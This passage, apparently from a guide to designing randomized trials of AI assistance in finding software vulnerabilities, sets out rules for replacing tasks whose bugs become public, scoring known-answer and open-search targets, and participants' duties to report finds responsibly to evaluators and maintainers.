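3. Sessions that start after that moment don't count, for either group. A session that had already started can count if it stayed offline and ended the same day.
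4. A reserve task takes the bug's place, in an order that the organisers have already drawn at random.
5. If fewer than eight tasks remain, the trial stops and the organisers publish what they have as incomplete.

If someone else privately reports the same bug, the task can stay, but the reserve should be ready. The evaluator may need many reserves in a long trial, because only about six of 12 bugs would stay unknown for 150 days at the highest rediscovery rate considered earlier.

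The organisers can register these rules publicly without naming any target, and publish a hash of the full plan. If they have to change the scoring, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for them to report both the original and revised analyses.

A bug that has become public is still useful for practice sessions, checking that the scoring works and testing exploitation. RAND's retest was possible only because the old challenges still ran. Keeping a bug in real software runnable means storing the vulnerable version and its whole set-up, since the project's website may soon offer only the fixed version.

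### Combining known-answer and open-search tasks

A trial can include both designs without extra instructions, because a decoy target is already an open-search task as long as participants get the same kind of objective for every target.

The known-answer tasks should provide the main comparison, because open search may produce too few finds to compare. If 2% of eight-hour sessions led to a new vulnerability, 54 people with one session each would find about one. Two finds in one group and none in the other would be very weak evidence of a difference. Still, an open-search find shows that someone could discover a bug the evaluators had not selected, which success on a chosen target cannot show.

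Each participant might therefore get three known-answer targets and one open-search target. The organisers should score the two kinds separately, because adding more open-search targets would lower a combined average even if the participants were just as good.

### What participants must report

Participants may find bugs the maintainer doesn't know about, either in an open-search task or while looking for something else in a known-answer task. Before the trial, they should agree to report every suspected vulnerability to the evaluator immediately, including unfinished ideas and bugs in the test equipment. They should not try an attack on anyone's live system, even to check whether it works.

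The evaluator then has a duty to confirm the find and send it to the maintainer, even if the trial is still running. One working day seems a reasonable target. If an early fix makes a target public, the rule for dropping tasks applies.

Participants may also work out a bug after the session, so the agreement should cover later ideas that come from the trial's material and give participants a secure way to send them. To avoid silencing participants indefinitely, the agreement should let them send a report directly to the maintainer if the evaluator has not passed it on within seven days.

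When several people find the same new bug, each should get the points, and the evaluator should send one report crediting them all. Any bounty can be shared equally. Paying only the first finder would encourage people to report half-checked suspicions early, and since AI may produce such suspicions faster, this incentive could affect the two groups differently. The evaluator should also tell the maintainer whether AI helped find the bug, so the maintainer knows to expect duplicates if it did.
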